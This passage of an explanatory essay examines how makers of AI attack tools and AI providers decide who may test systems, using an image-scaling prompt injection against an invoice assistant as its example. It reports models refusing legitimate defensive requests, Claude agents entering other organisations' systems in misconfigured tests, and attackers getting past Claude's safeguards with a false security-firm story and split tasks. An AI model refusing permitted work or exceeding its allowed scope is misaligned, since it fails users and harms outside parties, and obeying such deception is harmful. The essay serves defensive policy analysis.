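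Another option is to release the detector before the attack tool, which gives defenders a head start but also lets attackers check their work against the detector. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Grover, a 2019 model that wrote fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. When the researchers discarded every article their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect until the researchers retrained the detector on many of them. A tool that previews the shrunken picture is much safer to publish than such a detector, because it only shows what the model will receive and has no threshold for an attacker to stay under.

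Researchers can also publish the finding and delay the code. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text-writing model, which it released in stages because it feared misuse. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile. Their success shows that capable people could get around it, but most would-be attackers are less skilled, and a delay can still hold them back while defenders prepare.

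Delaying the release of test tools can also hurt defenders. In Garrity's data, the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of attacks was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. If researchers had published those flaws but held back their test tools for 90 days, more than half of the attacks would have begun before blue teams could use the tools. Delaying the code makes the most sense when defenders can fix the flaw without it, for example by limiting upload size.

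Publishing an attack tool too early is a harder mistake to correct than waiting too long, because researchers can't take back published code. SecurityWeek describes how the published source code of Mirai, malware that takes over household devices, led to copycat versions. Mirai appeared in 2016, and new variants were still turning up in June 2019.

Fixed test sets avoid some of these problems. Trail of Bits could have released finished pictures that reveal only a harmless nonsense word when shrunk, instead of a generator. A blue team could run them through its pipeline and look for the word, but a beginner couldn't easily change it into a command to send email. Each picture has to match the target's software, so the set would need to cover different shrinking methods and sizes. With three methods, four common sizes and 20 pictures for each combination, it would contain 240 files. ST3GG already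 includes such a set, with 109 example files that a blue team can use without the part of the tool that hides new data.

A skilled attacker could still work out the method from the examples, but could also learn it from the 2019 paper. The more serious drawback is that the test set can't adapt to a repair, so a blue team still needs a generator to test whether the repair works. A reasonable compromise is to publish the test set and give the generator to red teams that ask for it, if its makers can verify who is asking.

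## Can tool makers and AI providers tell a tester from an attacker?

If the makers of an attack generator want to give it only to red teams, they need some way to recognise a red team. AI providers have the same problem, because a user can ask a model to write the generator, make the hostile files or run the whole test.

Suppose an employee of the company with the invoice assistant gives a model the address of the upload page and types, "Make 20 test invoices that check whether text in a picture can get our assistant to send an email." The next day, a stranger sends the same sentence with the same address. The model could produce the same 20 files for both. The employee has a signed authorisation and wants to know which step to repair, while the stranger wants the company's invoices, but neither fact appears in the request, and the word "our" doesn't prove that the sender works for the company.

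OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from a programmer who wants to fix the code or from someone looking for a way into a system. Anthropic said, in describing the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model, that legitimate and harmful attack work differ in who is doing it and under what authorisation. It expected to block penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work on that model until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust.

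A provider could instead ignore the stated purpose and judge only the work requested. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, favour this because users can easily change the purpose they state. In their example, a user asks a model to search cloud storage for files likely to contain passwords, download them and delete the last day's activity logs. Three leading models refused the request when it had one introduction and complied when it had another, although the actions were identical.

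Their framework rates a request by how much of an attack it would complete, the harm that attack could do, the expertise required, the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users need it. This could make refusals more consistent, but the employee and the stranger would still get the same answer. Linder and colleagues suggest giving more access to users whose identity the provider has verified, which requires evidence from outside the request.

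### A declaration of authorised use

The simplest check is to make users declare that they have permission, but this proves only that they were willing to say so. ST3GG's authorised-use statement is even weaker, because nobody has to sign it.

In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, attackers told Claude it worked for a legitimate security firm and was doing defensive testing. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent, so the false claim may not have been enough by itself.

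Telling a model that security work is authorised can make it more likely to refuse, even when the claim is true. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues studied 2,390 requests from an American college contest in which student teams defended live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall. They refused 21.8% of those that mentioned authorisation or the contest, and 11.6% of the rest.

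Students may have mentioned authorisation more often when asking for riskier things. To test this, the researchers reworded the refused requests to leave out authorisation, and the refusal rate for requests that had mentioned it fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Because they reworded only refused requests, the rate could not have risen, so some of the drop may be chance. Newer models may also treat statements of authorisation differently.

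A declaration carries more weight in a contract. Under the terms of OpenAI's security programme, a customer whose use breaks the rules must cover any resulting third-party claims against OpenAI, without the usual limits on liability. An established company therefore has a strong reason to check its authorisation first, but an attacker using a false name does not.

### A check of identity or employer

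An identity check makes false names harder to use. Individuals who apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. If someone misuses their access, the provider knows whom to ban or report.

Checking someone's qualifications or employer doesn't show that they have permission to test a particular system. A qualified tester at a respected firm can attack someone else's AI assistant without permission, and an accounts clerk has a genuine company email address but no power to authorise a test. Anthropic therefore asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, though this confirmation is also the team's own declaration.

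Attackers also have reason to steal verified accounts. OpenAI said in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that from September it would require individual members to sign in with hardware security keys, which are physical devices. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* describes the identity and use-case checks as "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

Cobalt Strike's owners sold it under licence, but criminals used pirated copies. A provider that runs a model on its own servers has more control, because it can close a user's account and the user has no copy of the model.

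### Proof of control over the target

An online testing service can also ask for evidence that the user controls the target. One method uses a token, a long random string of characters:

1. The tester enters the address of the invoice assistant's upload page.
2. The service creates a new token and records which tester and which address it belongs to.
3. The owner places the token on the target. It can go in a file at an agreed location on the web server, or in the public settings of the domain name, which only the domain's managers can change.
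4. The service looks in that location itself and compares what it finds with its record.
5. If they match, the service unlocks the tool for that address until a set date. It checks again before each test, so the owner can end the permission early by deleting the token.

The stranger can enter the company's address and receive a token but can't place it on the company's server. Organisations that issue security certificates for websites check applicants in much the same way.

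The service should accept a token only from a location that uploads can't reach. If the invoice assistant, which takes files from anyone, stored uploads in a public folder and the service accepted a token from there, the stranger could upload the token as an invoice and pass the check.

Control of a server also doesn't prove authority to approve an attack on it. A freelance web designer may be able to add a file to the server without having that authority, and so may an intruder who has already broken in. The cloud host and the owner of the rented model may also have their own rules on testing, and the token doesn't show that they have given permission.

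Proof of control has a larger gap as a check on tools that make files. An attacker could set up an invoice assistant, prove control of it, collect the hostile invoices the service sends there, and forward them to a stranger's assistant. The check works much better for a tool that attacks over a live connection, because the service can cut that connection.

Anthropic uses a related check for customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider. An administrator links the cloud account by running a command or creating a special role in it. This proves that the customer controls the account that will use the model, but not that they control the system the model will test.

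### A limit to listed test systems

A tool's maker can also restrict it to listed test systems, for example by running it behind a firewall that blocks every other address. This stops a careless tester or a misbehaving AI agent from reaching a stranger's system, but it doesn't show what the user intends.

A list of permitted addresses stops an attacker only if somebody else controls it, because otherwise the attacker can add a stranger's address. A service could combine this limit with proof of control by accepting only addresses where it has found a valid token. The makers of a free program that runs on the user's own computer can't enforce either check, because the user can edit the program.

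Developers can also train a model to stay within the scope that researchers set, as OpenAI did with the model introduced in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), the model left a forbidden service alone in 99.93% of tests without safety instructions and in every test with them. But even a model that always stayed in scope wouldn't protect a stranger's system from a user who listed it as permitted.

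A written limit may also be wrong. The security company Sophos points out that in the misconfigured tests where Claude entered other organisations' systems, the prompt had told Claude it had no internet access. OpenAI advises customers to isolate their security agents, test the isolation regularly and enforce the permitted scope through software settings.

### How often models help with suspicious requests

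Many users pass none of these checks, so a model often has only their words to judge by. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports how six models responded to such requests in September 2026. All three researchers work for Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing.

Scale used 1,849 human-written prompts, each sent as a single message. The prompts covered eight kinds of attack capability, from scouting a target to stealing data, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another language model judged the answers and counted a violation when an answer was attack-oriented and specific enough to act on.

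The leading open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, produced violations on 44% of the prompts (about 814). Every closed frontier model did so on less than 16%, and the best two on less than 1% (at most 18).

These results concern cybersecurity requests in general, so the rates for hostile images or invoices could be quite different. Testing single messages also misses attackers who build up a request over a conversation. Scale scores whole conversations in its client work because three partial answers can add up to a working tool.

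A model that refused everything would score 0% for violations, so Oathout and colleagues also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. They argue that most people who ask AI models for security help are developers, students and defenders, and that an attacker who is refused will turn to a more permissive model. They say a refusal "protects no one" when a developer asks for an explanation of a port scanner, a program that finds network ports open to connections.

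Under their scoring rules, how serious a failure is depends on both the request and the answer. Handing over a working scanner is a medium failure if the user asked to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a target. This makes sense when the text is the only evidence, but it can mislead, because an employee who gives the address of the company's own upload page could look more dangerous than a stranger who leaves the address out.

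### Who can get verified access?

OpenAI and Anthropic now relax some safeguards for security workers who pass their checks. OpenAI calls its programme Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals aged 18 or over, companies, governments | Code review, malware analysis, incident response |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security testing and vulnerability research, with access to specialised models |
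| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, red teaming, writing attack programs |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing critical infrastructure such as power grids |

Approval reduces refusals but doesn't give anyone permission to attack a system. OpenAI says Daybreak doesn't authorise work on systems that the user neither owns nor has explicit permission to test, and Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full after approval.

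A company that wants Claude to attack its invoice assistant would probably need Red Team Access. An in-house team must show that its employer has an established security programme, for example through a recognised security certificate or a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. The team also needs certified testers, public work or an edited test report. A small company without a red team could hire a testing firm, but that firm needs its own approval and a second approval to work for clients. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team Access decisions.

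The choice of tier can greatly affect how much help a tester gets. In August 2026, OpenAI tested how often its models completed advanced security requests, such as getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only under Red, completed 95.0%. Blue is for more defensive work, so the test doesn't show that it is useless, but a lone researcher who wanted help with these attacks gained almost nothing from passing the check. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards under Blue.

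### What excluded researchers and students face

Some security researchers say Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026), a developer who teaches at Université Paris 8, welcomes a head start for defenders but argues that vetting favours companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts. The volunteers who maintain the free software those companies use may have to deal with automated flaw-finding without the same help.

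Students seem to have said little publicly about these programmes, but the contest that Campbell and colleagues studied shows how refusals can hinder them. The 2024 models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (closing off ways to attack it) and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders still faced high refusal rates across frontier models.

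A university can apply to Anthropic as an organisation, but Anthropic's evidence rules for Red Team Access describe in-house red teams, testing firms and government teams, and a class of beginners fits none of these well. Location can also count against an applicant. Anthropic said in an earlier version of its programme page that it considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the organisation to share its access. A careful tester could therefore be turned down for reasons unrelated to their own conduct.

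OpenAI and Anthropic have moved closer together on access. *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (Gold, 2026) reports that in April, OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, said powerful defensive tools shouldn't be only for the "Fortune 50". At the time, Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a tightly controlled group. It has since opened Mythos to individuals with Defense Access, while OpenAI reserves its specialised cyber models mainly for organisations.

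### What restrictions gain when open models exist

Refusing an attacker achieves little if a model that anyone can download will do the same work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro was comparable on cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models had lagged behind closed ones by six to ten months. AISI warns that these results don't predict whether open models will match the larger jumps made by more recent closed ones.

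A few months of limited access can still be valuable if defenders use the time. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla released fixes for many of them while only selected customers had access to the model.

Restrictions do much less to prevent an attack that needs no advanced model. The image-scaling attack has been public since 2019 and a free generator exists, so refusing to explain it to a student protects very few companies. Restrictions are easier to justify for an agent that can find vulnerable assistants by itself and adapt its files after each failure.

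Suppose 9,900 testers and 100 attackers want such an agent, and a provider's check approves 80% of the testers and 5% of the attackers. The check turns away 1,980 testers and 95 attackers. If 60 of those attackers then find a good enough open-weight model, the check has stopped 35.

These numbers are invented, but they show why a low violation rate isn't enough to justify a restriction. Stopping 35 attackers could easily justify it if each could shut down a hospital, but probably not if each could only make an assistant print a nonsense word. The 1,980 testers could also use the open-weight model instead, so they would lose less. But Campbell and colleagues expect defenders to depend more on models with safeguards, because their employers' rules limit what they can use, while attackers can choose any model or remove its refusals.
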